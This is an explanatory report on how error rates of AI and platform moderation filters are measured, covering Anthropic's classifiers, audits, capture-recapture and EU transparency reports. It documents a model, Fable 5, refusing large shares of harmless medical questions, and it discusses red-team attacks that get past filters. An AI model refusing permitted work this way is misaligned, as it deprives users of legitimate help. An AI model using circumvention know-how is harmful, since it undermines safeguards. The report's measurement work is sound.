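The successor system uses two stages. A probe, which is a detector that takes little compute, checks the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations ended in a flag.

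Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which would be an 87% improvement, but the two figures come from different tests. The 0.38-point figure was for a filter limited to chemical weapons, while the new system also covers biological, nuclear and radiological ones. A 2025 version with that wider scope had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, which would make the improvement look even larger. However, Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than two intermediate designs, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%.

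These differences partly reflect the choice of threshold. The researchers calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Any classifier can have a low refusal rate if its operator sets the threshold high enough, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of attacks that get through. The average can again hide differences between users. In a separate test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the conventional classifiers did.

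### Fewer fallbacks on Fable 5

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 sessions fell back to a weaker model less than 5% of the time on average. That average covers every kind of session, and most people don't use the model for biology. If 4% of sessions involved biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the average would still be under 5%.

Outside testers found a very different rate on medical questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model sets of fixed-answer questions before Anthropic loosened the filter.

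| Question set | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA (medical research papers) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any set. On MedQA, 92% of the refused questions came from the basic-science part of the exam. By the paper's figures, Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and only 3% of the rest. None of the 1,945 refused questions in these tests went to a weaker model for an answer.

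Okonkwo and colleagues also sent the 1,115 refused RareBench cases again, without the opening line that asked the model to act as a clinical decision support system. The model answered 104 of them (9.3%). Some of the change may be due to chance, since they didn't rerun the original wording for comparison. The filter was sometimes inconsistent even with the original wording. Of three Marfan syndrome cases in one part of the set, the model had answered two and refused one.

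Judged by harm, nearly all of these refusals were false positives, though many were intentional under Anthropic's launch policy.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that a narrower filter had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the filter's constitution to exempt harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In September it released Fable 5.1 with what it called improved safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company meant that users were less likely to trigger them, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

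A fall in blocks is different from a measured fall in errors. Suppose the launch filter caused 10,000 biology fallbacks, of which 9,000 were wrong, and the new one causes 1,500 on the same traffic. All of these outcomes fit an 85% cut:

| | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Wrongful-block share | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% | |
| New filter, if it distinguishes cases much better | 1,000 | 500 | 33% | 0 |
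| New filter, if it drops right and wrong blocks equally | 150 | 1,350 | 90% | 850 |
| New filter, if it drops more of the right ones | 50 | 1,450 | 97% | 950 |

The number of wrong blocks fell sharply in all three cases, as it had to, because the new filter makes only 1,500 blocks in total. If more than 15% of the old fallbacks were wrong, an 85% cut on the same traffic guarantees fewer wrong ones. Anthropic had said the launch filter would produce many false positives, so its claim to have reduced them is very likely true. The cut doesn't show whether the remaining blocks are more accurate or how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic did check that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate with the announcement.

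Part of the fall in blocks may also come from new rules, since a constitution that permits more questions produces fewer blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate. On live traffic, blocks can fall because people stop asking. A biologist who gave up on Fable 5 in June no longer triggers the filter, which lowers the fallback rate without making the filter more accurate.

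## How can missed harm be estimated when few people report it?

Anthropic did not announce a miss rate when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, and user reports could not have provided one, because people who get dangerous help from a model have no reason to report it. Other kinds of harm have victims or bystanders who may complain, so reports reveal those misses far better.

### Who is there to report it?

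Let *m* be the probability that a miss leads to a report that the operator confirms. An operator with 600 confirmed reports would estimate 600/*m* misses, which is 2,000 if *m* is 30% and 20,000 if it is 3%. If *m* is zero, the operator gets no confirmed reports however many misses there are, so the formula can't give an estimate.

The value of *m* depends partly on how many people see the harm. If 12% of people who receive a threatening private message report it, and each message has one recipient, then 12% of these messages are reported. If *v* people see a public post and each has a probability *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵛ. If *q* is 0.1%, the chance is 63% for a post with 1,000 viewers and 1% for a post with ten. Reports therefore overrepresent widely seen material. The formula assumes that viewers decide independently and are equally willing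 to report, which is wrong for a hateful post that circulates only among people who agree with it.

When a model helps someone plan a crime, usually nobody else sees the answer. Victims may later go to the police, but they will rarely know that a model was involved, let alone in which conversation. Outside researchers occasionally find a way past the safeguards, as Amazon's did, so *m* may not be exactly zero. But an *m* of one in 10,000 and an *m* of one in a million lead to estimates 100 times apart, and nobody can measure such a small probability from the few misses that are discovered. Correcting user reports therefore won't give a reliable estimate for this kind of misuse, and the operator has to search its own traffic.

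### How often people report what they see

Surveys can reach people who never report anything. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed children aged 11 to 17 for *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), and 73% recalled seeing at least one of the listed kinds of harmful content in the previous four weeks. Asked how they reacted, 47% said they had ignored it or scrolled past, and only 12% said they had reported it, even though 87% knew that reporting tools existed. According to Ofcom's *Wave 2 survey Technical Report*, 1,652 children answered these questions in November and December 2025, recruited through an online panel of adults. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* records a reporting rate of 11% in a survey before new British child-safety rules took effect in July 2025, so the rules seem to have changed it little.

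Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025) gives higher reporting rates. Of the children who had come across hate speech, 38% had reported it, as had 35% of those contacted by a stranger and 23% of those who had seen false or misleading information. Differences in the survey questions may explain part of the gap from Ofcom's 12%. A child who saw 50 hateful posts and reported one would presumably count as having reported hate speech, despite reporting only 2% of the posts.

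Differences in reporting rates between types of harm matter as much as the overall rate. If these percentages applied to individual posts, a platform that received equal numbers of valid reports about hate speech and misinformation would have about 1.7 times as much misinformation as hate speech.

Much lower figures come from inside Instagram. Arturo Bejar led user protection at Facebook until 2015 and later returned as a consultant. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of surveyed users had a bad experience on Instagram every week, that 1% of those users reported the offending content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. At those rates, out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience in a given week, about 5,100 would report it, and about 100 would see the content removed.

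The other 509,900 cases were not necessarily violations that the platform missed. Bejar also testified that, during his first period at the company, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically violate its policies. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to outsiders. According to an internal Meta document reproduced by the Molly Rose Foundation, the Instagram survey asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of problem because the company's other measure focused on policy violations. Such a survey can measure how much distress goes unreported, but someone must judge the content to determine how much of it the filter should have blocked.

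Reporting rates also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm. When Bejar's team redesigned Facebook's reporting process for teenagers, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed it rose from 11% to 82%. The same change on another platform could produce seven times as many reports about the same content. People may also stop reporting a harm that becomes common. Participants in research for the UK government's *The right moment for digital safety* rarely considered reporting, mainly because they saw problematic content so often that they preferred to scroll past. If violations doubled and users became half as likely to report each one, the number of reports would stay the same.

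### When no report counts as no harm

An operator that trains or tests a filter on its own records has to label the cases that nobody reported, and the easiest choice is to call them harmless. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the same practice in medicine, where patients who never had a test are often labeled healthy. For example, some definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, require a blood culture, so a patient who never had one doesn't have sepsis under those definitions.

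If the tests are accurate, the recorded rate of illness in a group is the true rate multiplied by the share of ill patients who got tested. Groups that doctors test less often therefore look healthier. Chang and Wiens call this *disparate censorship* and give the example of heart disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model trained on the records could learn to recommend fewer tests for women, which would widen the gap in the next set of records.

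Reports can mislead a filter in the same way. Suppose a platform allows 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 in each break the rules. Users report 40% of the violations in one language but only 4% in the other, where the reporting menu isn't translated. The platform would record 400 violations in the first language and 40 in the second. A filter trained on these records would treat posts in the second language as ten times less likely to break the rules, and might allow more of the violations that users rarely report.

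Chang and Wiens propose a correction that keeps the untested patients but doesn't assume that they are healthy:

1. Train one model to predict illness, using only tested patients, and another to predict who gets tested.
2. Give each untested patient a provisional probability of illness from the first model.
3. Retrain the first model on the test results and the provisional values. Its predictions, multiplied by each patient's chance of being tested, should also fit the recorded diagnoses.
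4. Repeat the second and third steps until the predictions settle.

They tested the method on simulated patients and on the hospital records of 5,301 real patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. For the real patients, they hid some of the answers according to invented testing rules. The method reduced the differences in performance between groups and ranked patients by risk about as well as the alternatives. But it assumes that answers are missing at random, which is usually not true of reports of harm.

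Even if the assumption held, the method couldn't find misuse that nobody reports. Chang and Wiens show that where the chance of a test is zero, the third step leaves the provisional value unchanged. For a secret request to an AI model, that value would be a guess based on the kinds of request that people report.

### What happened to 3,000 reported tweets

After someone reports a miss, the platform still has to act on it. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) measured how much difference a report makes through an experiment on Twitter (now X). He collected 6,148 tweets in July and August 2020, each from a different user. About 98% contained a slur about disability, usually aimed at another person, and the rest used a term that denies the Holocaust. He left out bots, new accounts and tweets that Twitter had already removed, then randomly chose half of the remaining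 tweets and reported them for hateful conduct, mostly the day after they were posted.

Within three weeks, Twitter removed 2.1% of the tweets he had not reported and 3.5% of those he had. Reporting therefore raised the chance of removal by 1.4 percentage points, or 66%. Because the reported tweets were chosen at random, they are very unlikely to have been worse than the others, which is always possible when users choose what to report. The 2.1% includes any removals prompted by Twitter's algorithms or other people's reports.

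The 66% increase is large in relative terms, but it took about 70 reports to get one more tweet removed. If Twitter had counted as misses only the tweets removed because of reports, it would have recorded about one miss for every 70 slurs reported.

Some of the tweets that stayed up may not have broken the rules. Paid annotators classified only about 30% of the sample as hate speech. Even if every tweet Twitter removed came from that 30%, it removed at most about 12% of the hateful tweets Jiménez-Durán reported. Twitter also used penalties that outsiders can't see, such as temporarily locking an account. It told Jiménez-Durán that 270 of 3,074 accounts in the reported group, or 8.8%, had broken its rules, although such notices don't always concern the reported tweet. He reported each tweet only once, and several reports might have had more effect. The results are also six years old, and the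 platform has since changed its owner and its rules.

### When an outside body reviews the refusals

In Europe, users can take a case to an independent body if a platform rejects their report. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six social networks from April 2025 to March 2026. The organization reviewed 1,433 cases in which a platform had left up content reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them (70%).

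| Platform | Hate speech cases reviewed | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

If the reviewers were right, these platforms wrongly refused to remove at least 1,006 items. The error rate across all their refusals may differ from 70%, because people chose which refusals to dispute. Courthouse News reports that civil society organizations filed a large share of the hate speech complaints. Three of these groups brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed disputes about content that a platform left up, and they won 68% of theirs. Some groups like these collect cases as evidence of wider failures, so they have reason to submit clear ones. A platform that handled 99% of reports correctly could still lose most of the disputes if campaigners brought only its worst mistakes.

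Platforms also influence which cases are reviewed. In about 1,100 further disputes about content left up, they didn't supply the material, so Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default. The 70% figure excludes those decisions. If platforms are slower to hand over material when they expect to lose, the reviewed cases will understate their error rate.

For the same reasons, the table can't show that TikTok misses more hate speech than YouTube. The results depend heavily on who files the dispute. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its cases and the Polish group NEVER AGAIN won 64%, so a platform's score could change with the mix of groups that complain about it. The results also depend on the subject, since platforms lost only 31% of the reviewed disputes about misinformation they had left up.

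The disputes are more useful for showing where a filter is weak. Most of digiQ's cases concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. An operator could draw a separate random sample of Slovak posts to check whether its filter misses more hate speech in Slovak or whether digiQ is just good at finding the misses.

### A ceiling on recall

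Confirmed reports set a minimum for the number of misses, as reversals on appeal do for wrong blocks. That minimum leads to a maximum for recall. Let *T* be the number of violating items that a filter removed and *M* the number it missed. Recall is then

*T* / (*T* + *M*).

If the operator has confirmed *C* different misses, *M* is at least *C*, so recall can't be higher than *T* / (*T* + *C*). In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes a million items and later confirms 140,000 misses from reports. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. The platform would therefore have broken a promise to catch 95% of violations, regardless of how many people report.

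If the platform also reversed 47,000 mistaken removals, *T* is at most 953,000 and the ceiling falls to 87.2%. Using an audit's best estimate of *T* instead of the highest value the evidence allows would be a mistake, because that estimate may be too low. Suppose a filter makes 100 removals, all correct, and the platform confirms five misses. True recall could be as high as 100 out of 105, or 95.2%. If an audit suggested by chance that only 95 of the removals were correct, the formula would give a ceiling of 95%, which is below the recall the filter could actually have.

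The ceiling's main weakness is that other systems may also remove violating material. Suppose a hate speech classifier made the million removals, while a separate system that bans whole accounts took down another 400,000 hateful posts. The platform's ceiling is then 1,400,000 / 1,540,000, or 90.9%. The 87.7% figure would still be valid for the classifier alone, but it would be too low for the platform. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want operators to list every system that removes violating content in the area under study before publishing a ceiling.

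Some of these corrections, like some reversals on appeal, may follow from new evidence or changed rules rather than an error by the filter. If that were true of a fifth of the 140,000 corrections, the ceiling would rise to 89.9%. It would reach 95% only if that were true of about 62% of them.

A ceiling is not an estimate, and the true figure may be far lower. With a million correct removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall depends on what share of all misses the reports revealed:

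| Share of misses that led to a confirmed report | Total misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140,000 | 87.7% |
| 50% | 280,000 | 78.1% |
| 10% | 1.4 million | 41.7% |
| 1% | 14 million | 6.7% |

If reporting on the platform resembled what Ofcom found among British children, and reviewers confirmed every valid report, recall would be close to the value in the third row. The Twitter experiment suggests that reviewers may confirm far fewer valid reports than that.

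Misses that only outsiders recognize don't lower the ceiling, because *C* counts only corrections the platform made. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had carried out its decisions on the three campaign groups' disputes. A platform that rejects such decisions has a higher ceiling than if it had carried them out. For secret misuse of an AI model, *C* is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 100%, so the ceiling can't be used to detect even a very poor filter.

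### Searching ten million allowed cases

Without reports, an operator can draw a random sample of the cases its filter allowed and have experts look for misses. Misses are often so rare that a sample of ordinary size contains none. Suppose a filter allowed ten million cases, including 600 misses. A random sample of 2,000 would contain 0.12 misses on average, and 89% of such samples would contain none. By the rule of three, an operator with a clean sample could conclude only that there were probably fewer than 15,000 misses.

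The operator can use the filter's scores to decide where to look for misses. Suppose 10,000 of the allowed cases scored just below the blocking threshold and contain 500 of the misses, while the other 9,990,000 contain 100. The operator splits its 2,000 reviews evenly between the two groups.

| | Scored just below the threshold | All other allowed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed cases | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
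| Actual misses | 500 | 100 |
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses found (typical result) | 50 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 500 | 0 |
| 95% range for misses | about 370 to 630 | 0 to about 30,000 |

The operator now has a good estimate for the high-scoring cases and could find every miss among them by reviewing all 10,000. But finding no misses in a sample of 1,000 from the other group is compatible with a miss rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 misses. If the filter correctly blocked 4,000 violations, its recall could be 87%, the true value in this example, or as low as 12%.

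Narrowing that range requires a large sample. The operator would need to draw 30,000 cases from the low-scoring group and find no misses to conclude that the group contains fewer than about 1,000. Reviewers who mistook just one harmless case in 1,000 for a miss would report about 30 false misses in a sample of that size, compared with an average of 0.3 real ones.

A low score doesn't guarantee that a request is safe. If a user disguises a harmful request well enough, the filter gives it a low score, so the most skillful attacks end up in the low-scoring group, where sampling works worst. Ranking cases with a different detector that doesn't make the same mistakes as the filter could move some of these attacks to the top. The operator would still have to sample the cases that both detectors rate as safe.

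### Random samples from real and simulated traffic

Jiménez-Durán's study of Twitter also shows how few violations a fairly large random sample can contain. In August 2020 he had three people label each of 9,991 randomly drawn tweets. At least two of the three called 0.56% of the tweets hate speech, and all three agreed on 0.11%. In a larger sample, 5.6% of tweets scored above a commonly used cutoff on an automated toxicity measure. The estimated prevalence varied by a factor of about 50 depending on the definition.

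Within a month, Twitter had removed none of the tweets that the annotators called hateful. It had suspended the accounts behind 3.6% of the tweets that a majority called hateful and 9.1% of those that all three called hateful. The suspension rate seems to be higher for clearer violations, but by the study's percentages these are two accounts out of 56, including one of the 11 in the unanimous group. The 95% intervals for the two rates are 0.4% to 12% and 0.2% to 41%. Twitter also suspended the accounts behind 1.9% of all tweets in the random sample, so both suspensions may have been unrelated to the hateful tweets.

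*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built for a model that continues stories. The filter had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. To measure how often it missed one, the researchers had people label 100,033 random story excerpts at least twice each, with a further check where the labels disagreed. They found 2,447 injuries. Three versions of the filter each missed two of them, and a fourth missed three.

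The filter achieved a recall of about 99.9%, but only by also rejecting about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. A story generator can write another sentence when one is rejected, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

The retries complicate the estimate because some story openings lead to many rejected sentences before the filter accepts one, so the test sample contains too few of their accepted sentences. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this with inverse-probability weighting, based on how often the filter accepts a continuation of each opening. They estimated that between 2.2 and 4.9 of every 100,000 accepted sentences contained an injury, depending on the version.

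The 95% intervals began at zero and ended between 5.6 and 10 per 100,000. The true rate can't be zero if the labels are right, because the sample contained failures. The intervals reached zero because Ziegler and colleagues calculated them with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original one, and some of these new samples contained no failures. A bootstrap also can't include kinds of failure that the original sample missed. The researchers warned that their intervals were probably too narrow, since a few undetected failures with large weights would make the true rate substantially higher.

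The study is four years old, but such rare events are still hard to count with larger models. More than 200,000 human labels revealed two or three misses for each version of the filter, in text where 2.4% of excerpts contained an injury. Labelers disagreed about 391 excerpts, more than 100 times the number of misses. If dangerous requests are much rarer than injuries in fiction, the same amount of labeling would probably find no misses.

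Some operators, such as Pinterest, now use language models to label much larger random samples. Published figures from AI companies are harder to use. For example, Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of live traffic, but that figure doesn't estimate how common violations are, because it includes harmless requests and leaves out violations the classifiers missed.

### Red-team success is not prevalence

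Companies often test filters by hiring people to attack them, a practice called *red-teaming*. A successful attack proves that a filter can miss harm, but it doesn't measure how many misses occur in ordinary use.

In Redwood's project, contractors working by hand needed an average of 20 minutes to find an injury that the original filter would accept, and 13 minutes with a tool that suggested changes of wording. After the researchers trained the filter on earlier attacks, these times roughly doubled, to 44 and 26 minutes. Yet in the random excerpts, the original filter and the final version each missed two injuries out of 2,447. The sample showed no improvement, but it was too small to rule one out.

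An operator needs to know how often people attack to convert an attack success rate into a number of misses. If 5% of attacks succeed, 20 attacks per million requests cause one miss, while 2,000 cause 100. The operator can count the attacks the filter blocks, but this count leaves out successful attacks because the filter classifies them as harmless.

The success rate depends on who is attacking. Redwood's contractors tended to produce borderline injuries, while the researchers, who used different strategies, found more blatant ones. Real attackers may be less skilled than a professional red team, but they can copy a published method and use it thousands of times. Ordinary users may also get harmful answers without attacking the filter, and a red team's success rate doesn't cover those cases.

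### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a later catch carry the mark. The same method, called *capture–recapture*, can estimate the total number of misses from two incomplete lists. Suppose an audit finds 200 misses, user reports reveal 300, and 30 are on both lists. The reports then include 30 of the audit's 200 misses, or 15%. If they also include 15% of all misses, the total is 300 / 0.15 = 2,000. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. With an overlap of only 30, the margin of error from chance alone is about 600 either way.

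The method assumes that a miss on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. But auditors and users both notice obvious violations more easily than subtle ones. The following invented figures produce exactly the same counts:

| | Obvious misses | Subtle misses | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Found by the audit | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found through reports | 125 | 175 | 300 |
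| On both lists | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 500 | 3,500 | 2,000 |

The method gives the right answer for obvious and subtle misses separately, but only half the true total when it is applied to both together. Obvious misses make up most of the overlap, so reports seem to catch a larger share of all misses than they do. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for estimating wrongful removals from audits and appeals, and call the result "unstable to the point of uselessness".

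The estimate can also be too high. If a platform takes down reported posts before the auditors draw their sample, few misses can appear on both lists, and the small overlap raises the estimate.

A truly random audit would avoid much of the problem, because subtle misses would be as likely to enter the sample as obvious ones, though the auditors would still have to recognize them. But an operator with such an audit hardly needs capture–recapture. If it reviewed a tenth of all allowed cases and found 200 misses, it could multiply by ten and estimate 2,000 without any reports. The overlap between the audit and the reports would still show that reports reveal about 15% of misses, and the operator could use that figure to interpret its reports until the next audit.

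Capture–recapture also does not count misses that neither list could have included. If the operator in the example had also given 10,000 dangerous answers in private conversations that no auditor sampled and no user reported, both lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 2,000.

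## Can outsiders check the error rates that companies publish?

Random audits, random release and searches of allowed traffic all need data that only the operator holds, so outsiders depend on what the operator publishes. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online services to publish error figures for their automated moderation. The largest platforms issued their first reports in a common format in early 2026, which gives outsiders figures to test.

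### What companies have to report

Article 15(1)(e) of the Act requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Under Article 42(2)(c), very large platforms must also report these indicators separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Neither article defines accuracy.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) supplies a reporting template that gives outsiders some of the information they need to check published error rates. Companies must report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system, and describe the data and method behind these figures. *Precision* is the fraction of blocks that were right, or one minus the wrongful-block share.

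The instructions ask for precision and recall "for automatically removed content". A sample of removed posts is enough to calculate precision, but recall also depends on the violations that the filter left up. A company that tested only removed posts could not calculate recall.

### Three sources for an accuracy figure

Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company can comply with the Act's wording by calculating accuracy from complaints, having reviewers re-judge a sample of removals, or merely describing its system in words.

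Suppose a company removes a million posts, receives 40,000 appeals and grants 20,000 of them. If it defines accuracy as the share of removals that nobody overturned, it can report 98%. Outsiders can't use the appeals to check this figure, because the company calculated the 2% error rate from the same 20,000 reversals. If the company grants only 5,000 appeals instead, its reported accuracy rises to 99.5% with no change to the filter. This method costs the company almost nothing, since it already has the records.

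Outsiders can't check an error rate that a company describes only in words. If the company publishes a figure from re-judging a sample of decisions, outsiders can use the number of decisions reversed on appeal as a separate check, because the sample doesn't depend on who complained. Re-judging a sample costs more than counting reversals, and it yields too few cases for a useful estimate in languages with few users or for rare kinds of violation.

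*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) notes that in older reports, Instagram gave an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok gave an "error rate" of 1.4%. These figures don't show whether Instagram's filters were worse, because the two labels have no standard definitions, and Instagram's suggests a figure that depends on reversals. Now that companies must describe their methods, readers should at least be able to tell which kind of figure a report gives.

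### Measuring recall at a reasonable cost

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" in the Act should mean precision and recall, partly because plain accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare. They also argue on legal grounds that reports should show wrong removals and misses separately, since a wrong removal interferes with freedom of expression and a miss can leave people exposed to discrimination. Companies also have a right to conduct business, which limits how much measurement the law can reasonably demand.

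That limit matters most for recall. If two posts in 1,000 break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about 20 violations. If the filter caught 16 of them, the estimated recall is 80%, give or take about 18 percentage points. Cutting the margin to five points would take roughly 123,000 labeled posts.

Wei and colleagues propose reducing the labeling work with stratified sampling, using a trained classifier's scores to group the posts. In an invented example, ten million posts include 20,000 violations, and 16,000 of those are among the 100,000 highest-scoring posts. Labeling 10,000 posts chosen at random from the whole set gives an estimate of the number of violations with a margin of error of about 8,800. Dividing the same number of labels between the two groups by Neyman allocation cuts the margin to about 4,600. Simple random sampling would need about 36,000 labels to match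 that.

Wei and colleagues found in simulations that this approach estimates recall efficiently, then tried it on part of Reddit. For that test, they had to choose among several definitions of recall that the Act's wording allowed. The template doesn't include counts of right blocks, wrong blocks, misses and right passes, though they note that these four counts would let readers calculate any rate they wanted.

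### What the first figures imply

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the new reports of eight social networks for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave error figures for all 24 languages. X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

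The overall figures reveal more than they seem to, because accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test cases were violations. Call that share *v*, and let *A*, *P* and *R* be accuracy, precision and recall. Misses make up *v*(1 − *R*) of all cases and wrong blocks make up *vR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together they are all the errors, 1 − *A*, so

*v* = (1 − *A*) / [1 − *R* + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

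The last column below shows the result of this formula for each platform, assuming the platform used the standard definitions and the same cases for all three of its figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
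| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

Snapchat's three figures are mathematically inconsistent with each other, and rounding is too small to explain the discrepancy. At least one of them must come from different cases, a different way of averaging or a nonstandard definition.

For Pinterest, X and TikTok, the implied shares are far too high for ordinary traffic. Annotators labeled about half a percent of the random sample of tweets from 2020 as hate speech. These platforms may have tested their filters mostly on posts that the filters had already flagged, which would fit the template's wording. Their recall figures would then leave out most misses, and Facebook's 52% could come from a stricter test rather than a worse filter.

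Precision from such a test doesn't apply to ordinary traffic either. X's figures imply that its filter wrongly blocked about 0.6% of the acceptable posts in the test. If it had the same false positive rate and recall on traffic with 1% violations, its precision would be about 63%, not 99.8%. Its actual precision could be much higher, because most ordinary posts look nothing like a violation.

YouTube's filter apparently missed nearly every violation in user content, and its accuracy was almost the same as if it had blocked nothing. YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way, since it reported recall of 99.96% for advertising. Outsiders can't tell from the published numbers whether it did.

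### Do a company's own records agree?

Outsiders can also compare a company's records with each other. Sekwenz and colleagues did this for Instagram's first four reports under the Act, all from before the template became mandatory.

They began by checking whether the figures in each report added up. In the first report, the listed categories accounted for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million content removals. The other 71.4 million, or 94%, appeared only in a total that included unspecified "other violations".

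Next they compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must file a statement of reasons for each restriction. For April to September 2024, Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations, but the database contained 12.6 million. In the following period the database contained more than the report, 23.7 million compared with 18.5 million.

Instagram's content removals fell from 76.3 million in the first report to 6.8 million in the fourth, and the company gave no explanation. The drop could reflect less prohibited material, weaker enforcement or a new way of counting.

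The European Commission has since matched the database's categories to the template's, partly to make such comparisons easier, but large gaps remain. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported restricting user content 30 million times on its own initiative for breaking its terms, while the database held 170,000 such restrictions. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions in response to users' notices of illegal content, while the database held 1.8 million.

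Discrepancies like these show that at least one record is incomplete or counts something different, but they don't show how many decisions were wrong. A company whose records match could still have a filter that makes many errors. Outsiders also can't re-judge the decisions in the database, because its entries describe each action without identifying the post.

With the new reports, outsiders can try the reversal test on a published figure. TikTok's precision of 97.6% means that 2.4% of its automatic removals were wrong. By Maynard's tally, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same six months. That is 2.8% of the 258.7 million restrictions that TikTok reported imposing on its own initiative for violations of its terms. If all these figures described the same decisions, either the published precision would be too high or at least 13% of the reversals did not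 correct a mistake.

But the figures probably describe different decisions. Complaints can concern restrictions that human moderators imposed, or a refusal to act on a user's notice, and some of the reversed decisions will date from before July. The number of restrictions is also uncertain, since the database has only 169.2 million for TikTok, which would raise the share reversed to 4.2%. Only TikTok could resolve the question, by matching each reversal to the original decision.

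### Anthropic's first report under the Act

Some AI companies now publish these reports too. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and consists of a short overview and completed templates. According to the overview, classifiers built from Claude models look for policy violations, and a separate system compares uploaded images with known child abuse material. Anthropic and its search provider also block certain web addresses, and Anthropic takes action against accounts.

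The overview gives no accuracy, precision or recall figures and refers readers to the templates for data. In it, Anthropic warns that the format is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai and says it filled in the templates as far as was applicable and reasonably practicable.

The report's scope limits its use even for a reader who has every number. It covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, and the overview doesn't list them. The reporting period ends five months before the launch of Fable 5, so the report can't help with the dispute over that model's filters. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* also accompanies a set of templates, which cover all of 2025.

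The checks that Sekwenz and colleagues used on Instagram also work on AI companies. Anthropic's transparency page gives a total of 15,079 reports of child abuse material or exploitation for the first half of 2026, then lists three kinds that add up to 14,825. The other 254 may belong to a kind the page doesn't list. Of the listed reports, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those turned out to be mistaken, so readers can't estimate the classifier's precision from the page.

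### Declaring a target in advance

The reversal test is meant for an error budget set in advance, but the Act doesn't require companies to set one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want companies to declare targets for precision and recall before the reporting period starts.

They list the minimum that a company would have to publish for an outsider to run the check:

- the group of decisions that the target covers, including the policy area, language, type of filter and dates
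- the number of decisions in that group, and how many of them users could appeal
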